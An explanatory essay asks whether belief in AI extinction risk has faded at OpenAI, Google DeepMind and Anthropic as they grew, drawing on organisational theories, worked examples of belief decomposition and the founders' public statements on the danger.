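# Have AI companies' founding beliefs about extinction risk faded as they grew, and how can sincerity be tested?

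## The companies, their founding claims and the two disputes

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Founders of all three have said that the technology they set out to build might end humanity. This danger is usually called extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. In many surveys, the term also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Researchers also share estimates of "p(doom)", a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, often without specifying which catastrophe they mean.

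Each company began as a small group and now employs thousands of people. Some outsiders think the founding fear of extinction has faded with growth and money. Others think that many who profess it never meant it, or work there for the pay. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly sided with Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Hubinger's was widely seen as either a public-relations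 blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. These readings conflict, because calling the post a blunder implies that Hubinger meant what he wrote.

### Three founding stories

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind. The founders' advertised purpose was to build a machine with general intelligence and then use it on other problems, especially in science. They also worried about extinction risk, but this was more a concern about the project than their reason for starting it. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before the company existed, and the founders asked Google for an ethics board when they sold.

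OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In their launch announcement, they promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need to earn a financial return, and mentioned possible damage to society only in general terms. By then, Altman and Musk had both spoken of a threat to human survival. The founding was also partly motivated by fear about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI that would outdo people across the board, which the company aimed to build. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders did not think any one person should control it, "no matter how good their intents are". The worry about who will control AGI is separate from the worry that nobody will be able to, so a founder can lose one and keep the other.

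Altman gave that testimony in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims for that reason. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned their original purpose.

Of the AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to existing solely because of extinction risk. Seven people who had worked at or with OpenAI founded it in 2021, saying that they wanted safety to be central to how a company builds powerful AI. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, lists them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh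 shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a declared public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording does not mention extinction, so a board could honour it while thinking the chance of extinction negligible.

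Musk, who launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, so alarm among founders is not limited to the three companies. Meta started its AI group in 2013, when it was still called Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the group's first head, Yann LeCun, both dismissed the idea of such a risk. Meta therefore gives some indication of how a large AI laboratory behaves when its leaders have never professed that belief.

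### How fast the companies grew

The best staff counts start in 2023. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information, that Anthropic had more than tripled its staff that year and that OpenAI had more than doubled its own since February. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount for the end of 2024 and for September 2026, based on the company's own filing. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, provides a count for 2025. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 people and planned to reach about 8,000.

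| Date | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2022 | — | — | — | |
| Early 2023 | 375 | — | 85 | Pasricha |
| Late 2023 | 770 | — | 300 | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | — | — | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| 2025 | — | — | 1,097 | Contrary Research |
| 2026 | about 4,500 (March) | — | about 5,300 (30 September) | Fortune; EconoTimes |

A dash marks a missing figure, though one may have been published. DeepMind would be hard to count anyway, because the 2023 merger brought in a whole group of Google researchers who had never chosen to join a company with DeepMind's founding story. OpenAI's latest number is uncertain. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, also gives roughly 4,500, but that may be the March figure carried over while hiring went on. The early Anthropic counts also disagree. Contrary Research puts growth since 2022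 at 471%, which implies about 190 people that year, more than twice Pasricha's figure for the start of 2023.

Still, most employees of both companies joined after the founding, so their beliefs about extinction, whatever they are, did not come from being there at the start. Even if nobody had left Anthropic since late 2023, the people there at that time would make up no more than about 6% of its staff in September 2026. The same calculation for OpenAI gives at most 17% by March 2026. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality, on the principle that "talent density beats talent mass". Less than two years later, the company was more than five times as large.

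### What "faded" could mean

People who say the belief has faded may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that believers are now a smaller share of the staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of Anthropic's 300 employees in late 2023 thought extinction was a serious possibility, and that only 30% of the next 5,000 hires did. If everyone stayed and nobody changed their mind, the share of believers would drop from 80% to about 33%, while their number would rise from 240 to 1,740. This is a composition change, meaning that a group's average shifts because of who joins and who leaves. Whether it amounts to fading depends on whether the share or the number of believers matters more for how a company behaves.

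They may instead mean that the same people believe it less than they used to, which is conversion. This is not necessarily a bad sign. A researcher who gave extinction a 30% chance in 2016 and gives it 5% today may have learned from a decade of working with real systems, or may have grown comfortable. An average over all staff cannot separate conversion from composition change. Separating them requires questioning the same people twice, or at least comparing cohorts (groups who joined in the same period).

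The last meaning is that the belief has less influence on decisions. A founder may put the same odds on catastrophe as ten years ago but approve a product launch they would once have held back, because customers, investors and rivals now weigh on the decision too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues something close to this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the share-sale document. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many people worried about extinction fear this process most.

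Mowshowitz also complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Other readers had the opposite impression. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the warning to investors that Anthropic's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", something hardly any company has ever told prospective shareholders. Neither observation reveals much about what anyone at Anthropic thinks. Lawyers draft the risk section of an S-1 largely to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they have reason to list every danger and describe each one flatly. Mowshowitz found a quieter statement of the belief, which doesn't show that anyone has stopped holding it.

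### Belief, avowal and motive

The dispute over sincerity also mixes up what a person believes, what they say they believe (their avowal), and why they do the job.

Four engineers at one of these companies might all tell a friend that AI could kill everyone. Anna believes it and took the job to make that less likely. Ben also believes it, but took the job because it paid best. Chloe doesn't believe it; she loves the research and repeats the line because everyone at lunch does. Dev doesn't believe it either; he came for the shares and repeats the line because it helped in the interview. Only Chloe and Dev are insincere, and only Ben and Dev are there for the money. Evidence that Ben works for money therefore doesn't show that he is dishonest, and evidence that Chloe is pretending doesn't show that she is greedy.

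People can also believe in the risk without avowing it. A fifth engineer might say nothing for fear of alarming customers or looking odd to new colleagues. Self-serving beliefs are a harder case. Self-interest has skewed them, but the person holds them honestly and so will pass any test for lying.

Anthropic's employees stand to make so much money that it is very hard for outsiders to judge their motives. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that the staff's combined holdings are worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million per employee. Early hires raise that average considerably, but the analysts Cameron cites still estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each. Anna and Ben would both be rich, whatever their reasons for joining. Fore also reports that Anthropic has increasingly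 tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. That may well bring in more people like Anna, but it also gives Dev a reason to say what Anna would say, since interviewers can only hear what candidates tell them about their motives.

Silicon Valley distinguishes missionaries from mercenaries, and Altman used these labels in a 2025 memo to staff when Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers. John Doerr, a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins, popularized them around 2000 in talks about internet entrepreneurs. Doerr described mercenaries as opportunists who watched their competitors and wanted to get rich quickly. Missionaries, he said, liked money too, but they cared about customers and about making something that mattered, and were committed for the long term.

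People often link the idea to Randy Komisar, who later joined the same firm, and his book *The Monk and the Riddle* (Harvard Business School Press, 2000). Komisar had left law for business after finding legal work "extremely narrow and routine" (quoted in Radcliffe, *Book Review*, 2007). In the book, he urges aspiring founders to do work they care about now rather than wait until they are rich. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review's *New Biz Classic* (2000) expected to find it on the shelves of anyone who had thought of leaving a comfortable job for a startup.

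Doerr, an investor, applied the labels to founders. He preferred missionaries because he thought they built better and longer-lived companies, and so better investments. The distinction had nothing to do with whether the product was dangerous. When the labels are applied to an AI company's employees, a "missionary" is someone who works there mainly because of the stated mission, and a "mercenary" is someone who works there mainly for pay, status or interesting work, whatever they think of the risk. Ben is a mercenary who believes the risk is real. Chloe loves the research, but she is also a mercenary by this definition, which some readers will find unfair to her. Since a company's mission may be to spread the benefits of AI, an employee can be a wholehearted missionary and still think the talk of extinction is nonsense.

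### Why a believer might build it anyway

Many people find it absurd to build AI while believing it might kill everyone. They argue that anyone who truly believed this would refuse to work on it. The usual answer is that advanced AI is coming whether or not any one person helps, so it is better for more careful people to build it.

Let *q* be the chance of extinction if a given researcher stays away from the company, and *r* the chance if the researcher joins. On this argument, joining is the right choice whenever *r* is smaller than *q*, however large *q* is. A high p(doom) therefore makes the decision more important but doesn't settle it. Someone who puts extinction at 50% can consistently take the job if they expect to bring it down to 49.99%, and someone who puts it at 1% can consistently refuse if they expect their work to raise it.

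The decision then depends on the difference between *q* and *r*. To think that joining reduces the risk, a person has to believe that others would build the technology at nearly the same speed anyway, that a careful developer at the front can do safety research or shape rules in ways an outsider cannot, and that their own work does more to promote caution than to speed up the race. Critics usually dispute the last belief, and the industry's history supports their case. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had just bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely. Each attempt to put AI in safer hands added another competitor. Defenders reply that without those companies, people who worry less would have taken the lead. The argument tends to stop there because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

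As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A company would adopt that policy if it sincerely feared handing the lead to less careful rivals, but also if it wanted to keep its revenue.

The cases of Coxon and Hubinger show that a person's choice of job reveals little about whether they sincerely fear AI. Both worked at Anthropic, and both said publicly that the danger was grave. Hubinger also said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, under human control. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. If the safer-hands argument is at least reasonable, Hubinger could sincerely fear the danger and still stay. But a colleague who is only waiting for shares to pay out could make the same argument, so staying doesn't prove that someone believes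 in the danger.

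## What theories of organisations predict when a founding group grows

Scholars have long studied what happens to a group when it grows beyond its founders. Max Weber wrote about prophets and war leaders, Robert Michels about a socialist party, and later sociologists and economists about public agencies and firms. They disagree about who loses the founding belief, and some of their theories imply that a growing organisation can keep it.

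### From calling to livelihood

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Max Weber asked why people accept authority. One of his answers was charisma, a quality that leads followers to treat someone as exceptional or even superhuman. A purely charismatic movement has no salaries, careers or promotions. The leader calls disciples because of their own gifts, and they live together on donations or plunder.

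Weber thought a movement like this could exist only at its beginning. Its followers want it to continue, and the leader's staff want this even more because their position depends on it. The staff also want families and a secure place in society. So they create offices, rules and regular incomes, a process Weber called the routinization of charisma. He wrote that only a small group of enthusiasts will devote their lives to the call out of pure idealism. Most followers will sooner or later make their living from the movement, and Weber added that it would disintegrate if they did not.

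Weber's theory is about why people are in a movement, and it leaves open what they believe, since a salaried priest can still believe in God. For an AI company, it predicts more employees like Ben, the invented engineer who fears extinction but took the job for the pay, but not more like Dev, who only pretends to fear it. Weber would expect to find money in any movement that survived, so the money at Anthropic doesn't prove that nobody there means what they say.

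Weber also expected the disciples to start using training or eligibility tests to control who could join them. He thought a test could reveal or awaken charisma, but that nobody could teach it. Anthropic's effort to hire people who care more about the work than the money looks like a modern version of such a test. These tests keep out some people who are indifferent to the work, but they also protect the positions of existing members, and Weber described them as a way of closing the group.

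Weber was much less interested in whether anyone was sincere. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his charismatic types while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. For Weber's purposes, only how followers regarded the leader mattered. He noted that whole groups may fake loyalty out of opportunism. Yet he thought that a staff bound to its chief by material interest alone was unstable, which is why every system of authority tries to cultivate a belief that it is legitimate. A company whose staff worked only for material gain would therefore still have good reason to talk about its mission, so outsiders can't infer much about sincerity from how often it does.

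Weber's theory fits AI companies only loosely. They paid salaries from the start, and Weber warned that his pure types rarely occur in history. He also expected the staff's interests to become most visible when the leader disappears and must be replaced. Altman still runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic, so neither company has yet had to replace its leader permanently.

### Leaders who protect the organisation

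Michels asked why the German Social Democratic Party, which was devoted to equality, ended up under the control of a few officials. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) says he was an active member from 1902 to 1907 and describes the party as the first socialist party in the world with a million members.

Michels argues in *Oligarchy* that organisation leads to rule by a few ("Who says organization, says oligarchy"). Workers organise because they are weak alone, but ten thousand people cannot meet every week to settle every dispute, so they appoint delegates. Members control these delegates closely at first. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative could not open wage negotiations without a written authority signed by every member. As the work becomes harder, delegates need to know the law, speak well and understand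 the accounts, and members can no longer check what they do. Part-time helpers become full-time professionals who are hard to remove.

Socialism had by then also become a career. The party ran a school in Berlin for future officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement and 49 found posts in the party or the unions as soon as they finished. The other 40 went back to manual labour. Michels remarked that people who missed out on such posts tended to become discontented with the party.

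Michels argued elsewhere in *Political Parties* (1911), the source of this text, that the organisation then turns from a means into an end. Leaders whose income and standing depend on the party avoid anything that could destroy it, including a revolution. They can do this without lying about it or even noticing it. Many socialists reasoned that organisation was the only route to socialism, and that whatever protected the organisation therefore served the cause.

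An AI company's leaders can reason the same way. If only a careful developer at the front can make AI safer, then anything that keeps their company at the front makes AI safer, including the next funding round or product launch. They may be right, but Michels would expect them to believe this after some years in charge whether or not it was true, so their confidence is weak evidence for it.

Michels locates the danger to an organisation's founding beliefs in its leaders. AI companies never promised to be democracies, so it is no surprise that a few people run them. If those few make the important decisions, hiring many engineers who are indifferent to extinction risk changes little, and the beliefs that matter are those of perhaps a dozen people. Michels also noticed leaders using the fear of dilution to keep power. Revolutionary socialists in Germany, for example, defended a strong central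 executive as protection against "new and theoretically untrustworthy elements". In some branches, a member of eight or ten years' standing still counted as young, and nobody has been at Anthropic, founded in 2021, for that long.

Michels called his finding a law, which is too strong for a study that draws mainly on European socialist parties and unions. Jacobin, though critical of him, accepts a weaker version: professional officials tend to dominate large parties, and a worker who becomes one usually stops being working class. Michels himself allowed for exceptions. He thought the labour movement kept producing a few "free spirits" who questioned authority against their leaders' wishes. Hubinger, who publicly criticised Anthropic while working there, might be one, though Anthropic's leaders may have been happy for him to do so.

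### Values built into an institution

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave founders more hope. He defined institutionalizing as to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", according to AcaWiki's summary of his 1957 book, *Leadership in administration*. An organisation is a tool for reaching a goal, and it becomes an institution when people value it for itself, usually because it meets personal and group needs. Selznick's test was whether they would abandon the structure once something more efficient came along. Former students, for example, will fight to save a college that loses money.

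On this view, a founding belief can last after the founders leave if they build it into the organisation early enough. Suppose an AI company gives a safety team the power to delay a launch, promotes people who use that power well, and teaches each new hire why the team exists. A recruit with no opinion about extinction will then spend their working day acting as if it were a serious possibility. They may come to believe that it is, but even if they don't, the company still behaves partly as its founders intended.

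Employees who joined to prevent extinction may come to value the company itself, its habits and their friends there more than that goal. Selznick's test could distinguish this from devotion to the mission. If there were strong evidence that closing the company would make human extinction less likely, staff devoted to the mission would close it, while staff devoted to the company would look for flaws in the evidence. A company staffed only by people devoted to the mission would therefore hardly be an institution in Selznick's sense, because they would treat it as expendable.

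*Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a later essay on Selznick, describes a permanent tension between an organisation's economic goals and its values, both of which leaders have to uphold. On this view, whether the founding belief survives depends on how well they do so. That is plausible but hard to test, because the quality of leadership can be used to explain either outcome.

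### Why a growing company might become more alike

Ben Schneider, an organisational psychologist, expected an organisation's staff to become more alike over time, the opposite of dilution. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise the repeating cycle he described in 1987. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them (attraction), the organisation picks applicants who resemble its members (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition).

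If Schneider is right, a company founded by people who fear extinction will attract and favour applicants who share that fear, and employees who don't share it will tend to leave. The founders' outlook would then spread to thousands of people as the company grew.

Tests of the cycle's separate steps have given it little support. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment in which subjects received job offers from two organisations and had to accept one. Subjects who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which only weakly supports the attraction step. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined the people who leave and found no link between attrition and how similar the staff were in personality. Research on whole organisations has given more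 support to Schneider's claim that their members grow alike over time.

Both tests measured personality or basic needs, not what people thought of their employer's purpose. Two equally ambitious engineers can disagree completely about whether AI will kill everyone. When a company advertises a belief, applicants know about it before they apply, so sorting by belief might well be stronger there than sorting by temperament.

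Schneider's cycle can first preserve a founding belief and later remove it, and the later removal matters more for AI companies. The cycle makes a company's staff more like the people who already work there, and the founders may become a small minority as the company grows. If a company hires very fast for two years and takes whoever is technically best, its typical employee may no longer worry about extinction. Applicants who do worry would then do worse in interviews, and employees who do would get odd looks in meetings and leave.

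The cycle can also move belief from one company to another. If Schneider is right, the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI left both companies more uniform, because OpenAI lost some of its most worried people and a new company formed around them. Someone who looked only at OpenAI would see the belief fade, even though none of Anthropic's founders had changed their mind.

### Hiring, socialisation and turnover together

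Schneider's account leaves out what happens to people after they join. Harrison and Carroll include this in a computer model of hiring, socialisation and turnover, which they first published in 1991 as *Keeping the Faith* and develop in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021). Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they share the culture that management wants. The firm hires from applicants with varied scores and can be more or less selective. Managers and colleagues then influence new employees, most strongly in their early days. Employees with low scores are more likely to quit.

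In the simulations, the average score usually settled at a steady level, even when firms grew quickly. One might expect fast growth to destroy a culture, because newcomers soon outnumber the people who could teach it to them. Growth does bring in people with lower scores, but newcomers also change fastest, and those who don't change are the most likely to leave.

A much simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Founders score 100 and new hires score 40. Nobody leaves, and each year socialisation closes half of the gap between an employee's score and 100. The company doubles in size every year. After one year the average is 70, because half the staff are founders at 100 and half are new hires at 40. During the second year the average among those staff rises to 85, but an equal number of new hires at 40 brings the company's average down to 62.5. After the third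 year it is about 60.6, and it then approaches 60.

In general, if staff numbers grow by a fraction *g* each year, socialisation closes a fraction *s* of the gap, and hires arrive at *h*, the average settles at

100 − *g*(100 − *h*) / (*g* + *s*).

A company growing by 10% a year would settle at an average of 90. Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and at that pace the same assumptions give an average of about 54. Fast growth lowers the average, but never below the score that new hires start with, and the average recovers when hiring slows. If the company that doubled every year stopped hiring, its average would rise from 60 to 80 in one year and to 90 in two.

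That optimism depends on socialisation working as well in a large company as in a small one. Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger doubt that it does. In their model of corporate culture, people learn from one another how cooperative to be, but they can keep track of only so much. Past a critical size, cooperation deteriorates rapidly and the firm faces a growth crisis. The model covers cooperation rather than belief in a danger, but the worry also applies to belief, since a founder can have dinner with thirty employees but not with three thousand. If socialisation closed only a tenth of the gap each year, the company that doubles annually would settle at about 45, barely above the level of its new hires.

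The score in Harrison and Carroll's model measures agreement with what management wants now. If leaders stop caring about extinction, good socialisation will spread their indifference as efficiently as it spread their concern. An employee can also learn what to say without believing it, as Chloe did, and still score highly on most measures of culture.

### What higher pay does to the mix

Unlike these theories, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, gives pay a precise role. It models workers who care about their employer's mission.

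In the basic model, a worker chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus *b* and satisfaction worth *θ*, which is zero for someone indifferent to the mission. The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*. The employer gains *π* from success and pays out *b*, so it chooses *b* to maximise (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*). If *θ* is smaller than *π* and rival offers don't force the bonus up, the employer sets *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2, and the worker's effort is (*π* + *θ*)/2.

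If *π* = 0.8, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and supplies an effort of 0.4. A worker who does care, with *θ* = 0.4, gets a bonus of only 0.2 but supplies an effort of 0.6. Employers with a mission therefore want workers who share it, and those workers will accept less money to work for them.

When a company becomes rich and raises pay, it also attracts applicants who care less about its mission. Suppose that Anna and Dev can both earn $300,000 elsewhere, and that Anna values working on AI safety as much as another $100,000. Only Anna applies if the company pays $250,000, but both apply if it pays $350,000. A charity can use low pay to select people who care about its work, but a company as rich as Anthropic hardly can. It has to rely on interviews, in which Dev can seem as committed as Anna.

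In this model, higher pay doesn't make Anna care less. Experiments on mission and pay have addressed the separate question of whether money weakens people's motives. High pay may also attract believers who would otherwise have stayed at Google to support a family.

The mission in Besley and Ghatak's model need not involve extinction. They give reasons to expect that a company's mission-driven employees will share its current mission. If the founder has changed course, that may not be the mission the first employees signed up for.

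### Splitting up a change in average belief

These theories are about different groups of people, so a single company-wide average cannot distinguish between them. Algebra can show how much each group contributed to a change in that average.

Suppose someone measures belief at a company on two dates, where "belief" can mean either the share of staff who think extinction is a serious possibility or the average p(doom). Stayers (S) are present on both dates, leavers (L) only on the first, and joiners (J) only on the second. Stayers' share of staff is *v* on the first date and *w* on the second. B0 and B1 are the company's average belief on the two dates, and b is the average within a group.

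At the start, the company consists of stayers and leavers:

B0 = *v* bS0 + (1 − *v*) bL = bS0 + (1 − *v*)(bL − bS0).

At the end, it consists of stayers and joiners:

B1 = *w* bS1 + (1 − *w*) bJ = bS1 + (1 − *w*)(bJ − bS1).

Subtracting the starting average from the final one gives

B1 − B0 = (bS1 − bS0) + (1 − *w*)(bJ − bS1) − (1 − *v*)(bL − bS0).

The term with the two stayer averages measures conversion. The bJ term measures how far joiners differ from stayers, weighted by joiners' share of the company. The bL term does the same for leavers, with a minus sign because the average rises when people who believe less than the rest leave.

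An invented company has 100 people, 80 of whom believe that extinction is a serious possibility. Forty people leave, including 30 believers. The 60 who stay include 50 believers, who never change their minds. The company then hires 1,940 people, a quarter of them believers.

| Group | People | Believers | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60 | 50 | 83.3% |
| Leavers | 40 | 30 | 75% |
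| Joiners | 1,940 | 485 | 25% |
| Whole company at the start | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Whole company at the end | 2,000 | 535 | 26.75% |

Stayers make up 60% of staff at the start and 3% at the end. None of them changed their mind, so conversion contributes 0 to the change in the share of believers. Joiners contribute 0.97 × (25 − 83.3), or −56.6 points, because 25% of them are believers, compared with 83.3% of stayers. Leavers contribute −0.4 × (75 − 83.3), or +3.3 points, because 75% of them were believers, a smaller share than among stayers. In total, the share of believers falls by 53.25 points, from 80% to 26.75%, while their number rises from 80 to 535.

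Departures raised the average level of belief slightly, because the people who left believed a little less than those who stayed. A newspaper headline that 30 believers had walked out would be accurate but would give the wrong impression that departures had weakened the belief. If 35 of the 40 people who left had been believers, and 45 of those who stayed, departures would have lowered the average by 5 points.

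If all 50 believers among the stayers had lost their belief, with everything else as before, the company's final share of believers would be 24.25% instead of 26.75%. Most surveys could not detect a difference of two and a half points. The decomposition would show the loss as a conversion part of −83.3 points. The joiners' part would rise to +24.25 points, since the joiners would then believe more than the stayers. Each part compares a group with the stayers, so if the stayers change, the joiners' part changes even when no joiner has.

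Real companies have grown fast enough for this to matter. For example, a survey of everyone at Anthropic in September 2026 would mostly have recorded the views of people who arrived after 2023. The formula leaves out anyone who joined and left between the two dates. It also uses joiners' views only from the end date, when colleagues may already have influenced them, so separating hiring from socialisation requires surveying them on arrival too.

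### Where the theories disagree

Not every theorist wrote about every group, so some of the predictions below extend their reasoning to people they did not discuss.

| Theory | Later cohorts | Stayers | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | More join for a living, though they may still believe | Keep the belief and gain a stake in the organisation | Purists who dislike the settled organisation |
| Michels | Have little influence, whatever they believe | Leaders drift towards protecting the organisation | Dissenters and people passed over for posts |
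| Selznick | Absorb the belief if rules and roles embody it | Grow attached to the institution | People who think it has betrayed its values |
| Schneider | Resemble the staff who hired them | Grow more alike as misfits go | Doubters at first; believers once they are the minority |
| Harrison and Carroll | Start lower and catch up | Hold steady or move towards management's view | Mostly people who never fitted in |
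| Besley and Ghatak | Include fewer believers per hire as pay rises | Do not change | People whose mission no longer matches the company's |

A survey on a single date could easily mislead. If it found that Anthropic's 2025 hires worried less about extinction than its 2021 hires, the result would fit Besley and Ghatak's account, because pay had risen, and equally Harrison and Carroll's, because the newer people had had less time to absorb the culture. Surveying the same people again two years later would help to separate the two explanations, since the gap should shrink if newer hires absorb the culture over time and persist if higher pay changed who applied.

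Testing Schneider's theory requires a different measurement, the spread of opinion within a company. If he is right, the spread should narrow as the company ages, which is hard to reconcile with reports of a splintering culture at OpenAI. An average would not show this narrowing. A company where everyone puts the chance of extinction at 10% has the same average as one where a tenth of the staff are certain of it and the rest think it impossible, but only the second is likely to have heated arguments about it.

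In Michels's theory, leaders go on believing in the cause but come to see the organisation's survival as part of it. Even a perfect measure of their belief in the cause would miss this change. Detecting it would require observing what leaders do when the cause conflicts with the organisation's interests, for instance when a safety measure would make their company lose its lead.

Departures are the hardest part to judge from outside. A researcher who resigns over extinction risk may reach millions of readers, as Coxon did, while an engineer who leaves for a better offer attracts little notice. The public record therefore makes leavers look more worried on average than they are. Surveying the same employees repeatedly, including after they leave, would correct for this and provide every term in the formula.

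All these theories explain changes in belief by something inside the organisation. But an employee may also lower their p(doom) because they read a good argument or saw a safety method work, and that would have happened anywhere. Following AI researchers outside the companies over the same years would test this. If those researchers' p(doom) fell just as far, neither growth nor money is needed to explain why the employees who stayed changed their minds.

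## What the founders have said in public

Journalists, senators and podcast hosts have questioned seven founders about the dangers of AI for years, so their earlier answers can be compared with later ones. The seven are Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Elon Musk, first of OpenAI and later of xAI. Their answers show what they were willing to say, and the audience changed each time. A milder answer can therefore mean that a founder had become less worried, or only that the audience was more nervous.

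### The extinction statement and the seven records

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, lists the signatories from each company. They include Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Sutskever (then OpenAI's chief scientist) and four of Anthropic's founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. The lists include neither Brockman nor Musk, but two months earlier Musk had signed the institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter.

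The May statement refers explicitly to extinction, so nobody who signed it could later claim to have meant job losses. But the sentence they signed gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. It also didn't commit the companies to do anything.

| Founder | Before the company | At the founding | Around May 2023 | 2025–2026 | Pattern |
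|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2008: superintelligence could bring disaster | 2011: AI is the century's top risk | Signed | Slowdown "worth considering" | Steady, in milder words |
| Hassabis | Little | 2010: announces the aim of building AGI | Signed | AI could be "terribly destructive"; supports a slowdown | Steady since 2023 |
| Altman | Early 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity | Late 2015: general terms only | Signed | 2025: "manageable"; 2026: supports a slowdown | Softening, then a return |
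| Brockman | Little | 2015: general terms only | Co-wrote a post on existential risk | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Too little to judge |
| Sutskever | Little | 2015: general terms only | Signed; warned of extinction | Expects companies to grow more fearful | No sign of fading |
| Amodei | 2013: debates superintelligence | 2021: unreliable, opaque systems | Signed; 10–25% chance of catastrophe | 25%; calls for a slowdown | Steady, with a softer period |
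| Musk | 2014: "biggest existential threat" | 2015: spread AI widely to keep it safe | Signed the pause letter | Worse than nuclear weapons | Steady |

### DeepMind's founders

Legg's warnings are the oldest. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Shortly before DeepMind began, he suggested in an online comment that a parent organisation should back several teams trying to build AGI. It would work on safety in the background until one team made serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design safe. Legg therefore already feared the technology and wanted to build it, so DeepMind's later race for AGI is consistent with what he believed at the start.

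In a 2011 interview, a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after machines reached human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. At the end of that year he stood by his forecast that human-level AGI would most likely arrive around 2025.

In a December 2023 talk, *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years. TIME described him that year as the leader of DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI. In September 2026 he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that they listed "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among their concerns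 in their opening essay. Legg told the Financial Times that Amodei's call to slow down was "worth considering". That is cautious for someone who once allowed for a 50% chance of extinction, but his 2011 range was so wide that almost any later opinion would fit inside it.

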